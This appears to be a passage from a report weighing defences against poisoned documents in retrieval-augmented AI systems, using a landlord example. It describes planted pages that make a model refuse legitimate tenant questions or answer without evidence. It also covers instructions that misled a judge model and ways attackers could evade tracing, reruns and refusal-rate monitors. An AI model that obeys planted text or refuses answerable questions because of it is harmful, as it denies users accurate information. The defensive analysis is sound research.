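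Concentrated attention may also be normal for simpler questions. If only the city's register answers the tenant's question, a good model should focus on it. Ren and colleagues did not test this case or attacks that cause refusals. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not give. An attacker who knew the formula could pad a planted page with harmless text. If the padding drew little attention, Lₖ would grow while the sum stayed almost the same, so the page would look less dominant.

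### Tracing a bad reply to its source

When a user reports a bad reply, an operator can try to find and delete the documents that caused it. The program that Zhang and colleagues built for this, RAGOrigin, works in three steps:

1. It ranks the database by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the top five texts, then the next five, and so on. It stops once half of the groups have failed to reproduce the bad reply.
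2. It scores each text in those groups by its similarity to the question, by how well a small model can predict the question from the text, and by how likely the bad reply is given the text. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It splits the texts into two clusters by average score and labels the higher cluster as planted.

The researchers tested RAGOrigin, a tracing program, against four attacks that cause refusals, with five planted texts per question. It classified at least 97% of the examined texts correctly on NQ and HotpotQA. Once the operator deleted the texts it had identified, none of the attacks caused refusals on any of the five datasets. An earlier tracing program, RAGForensics, missed so many planted texts that the attacks still succeeded on 55% to 97% of questions after the deletions. Instructions in the planted texts seem to have misled the model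 that RAGForensics used as a judge. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per report on a server with eight graphics processors.

All four attacks were designed to produce a distinctive refusal about false or misleading information. A plain "I don't know" would probably be harder to trace because irrelevant texts also produce it, so many groups in step 1 would reproduce the reply without containing any planted text. Most of GPT-5.2's refusals under TabooRAG appear to have been plain "I don't know" replies.

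The method also assumes that users report honestly and that an attack caused the reply. Step 3 always labels some texts as planted, even when none are. A landlord could report a correct "yes" as false and get an entry in the city's register labelled as planted. If the operator then deleted the entry without checking it, the landlord would have removed evidence that planting a page could not remove. A person should therefore review each deletion.

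Tracing reduces whichever error users report, but they notice a wrong answer more easily than a forced refusal.

### Answering again without each document

A system that refuses could retry the question k times, leaving out a different document each time. If it answers when a particular document is left out, that document is worth checking.

Results from the jamming experiments suggest that rerunning a question with each retrieved document left out in turn would work against a single blocker. One of the runs would leave out the blocker and keep four clean documents. The three models tested lost at most one answer in ten when four documents were retrieved instead of five, so the check should recover about nine in ten jammed questions or more. If the system refused 17% of questions and reran only those, once for each of five retrieved documents, the average number of runs per question would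 rise from 1 to 1.85.

The check could increase suppressed abstentions, because when a system is right to abstain, the five reruns give it five more chances to answer without evidence. If each rerun had an independent 5% chance of producing such an answer, at least one would do so in about 23% of cases. The system cannot require the reruns to agree, because only one of them leaves out the blocker. The check could also discard a genuine notice that the city's records are unreliable. An attacker could respond by planting two documents, so that at least one remains in every rerun.

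The reverse check looks for answers that disappear when the system leaves out one document. It would catch a "no" based only on the landlord's page. But Zhang and colleagues found that for most NQ questions, only one retrieved text contained the correct answer, so a system that refused in all such cases would lose many good answers. It could keep them by telling the user that the answer depends on one source and naming that source.

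### A second search and records of sources

A second search can find evidence that the first one missed. It could reduce forced refusals if the planted page appears in only one set of results, and it could reduce suppressed abstentions if it finds a genuine record that contradicts the page. But the results for rewording and keyword search suggest that a new search of the same database would often return the same planted document. Querying the city's register directly would be a more independent check than searching the same web pages again.

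The effect also depends on what the system does when the searches disagree. If it refuses, the landlord can force a refusal by manipulating only one search. If it accepts an answer from either search, manipulating one is also enough to make it answer when it should abstain. He could also publish on several sites to appear in both searches.

Records of who published each document, and where, could reduce both errors. A TabooRAG document may look like a legal notice, but a program could use these records to trace it to the landlord's website rather than a court. The system could then give less weight to the landlord's warning about the register and to his claim that he was never fined.

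Strict rules about sources would increase false abstentions. A new tenants' association might be the only group to report a problem, and a system that trusted only established publishers would ignore the report. Attackers would also look for ways to publish on trusted sites, such as by commenting on a newspaper's website or editing a Wikipedia page. The records would therefore need to identify the author of each passage as well as the site.

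### Stating reasons and watching refusal rates

A system could name the document behind a refusal and give the reason. This would let users recover from forced refusals, though it would not prevent them. A tenant who read that the assistant had declined because of a page on the landlord's website would know to ask the city. The change might be easy to make, since nearly all the "I don't know" replies that Li and colleagues retested became explicit refusals once the prompt no longer required those words.

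However, the stated reason may be wrong, and it may repeat the attacker's invention. A reply that mentioned an invented harassment campaign against property owners would spread the claim to every tenant who asked. Detailed reasons would also show an attacker who tests documents on the target which claims work. The attacker could then choose a dull reason, such as incomplete records, that few users would question. Stating reasons does little about suppressed abstention, because the system answers instead of refusing.

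An operator could also monitor how often the system refuses questions on each topic. Suppose tenants ask about one landlord 16 times a month and the system normally refuses 17% of questions, or about three of them. If a planted page blocked 60% of the questions the system would otherwise answer, refusals would rise to about 11. An alarm set at eight refusals would catch this about 95% of the time, if the questions were independent. It would also go off by chance for about one in 400 unaffected landlords each month, or about 25 false alarms a month for an operator monitoring 10,000 landlords.

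Broader topics would produce fewer false alarms but could hide the attack. If 5% of housing questions were about the landlord, blocking 60% of the answers about him would raise the refusal rate for the whole topic by only 2.5 percentage points.

Monitoring could also reveal suppressed abstentions if the operator looked for sudden falls in refusals. It adds no errors as long as a person investigates each alarm before changing how the system answers. An attacker could evade the monitor by targeting a question that few people ask, or by using DEJA to produce evasive replies that the monitor counts as answers. The attacker could also flood the system with unanswerable questions, so that the operator came to regard a high refusal rate as normal.
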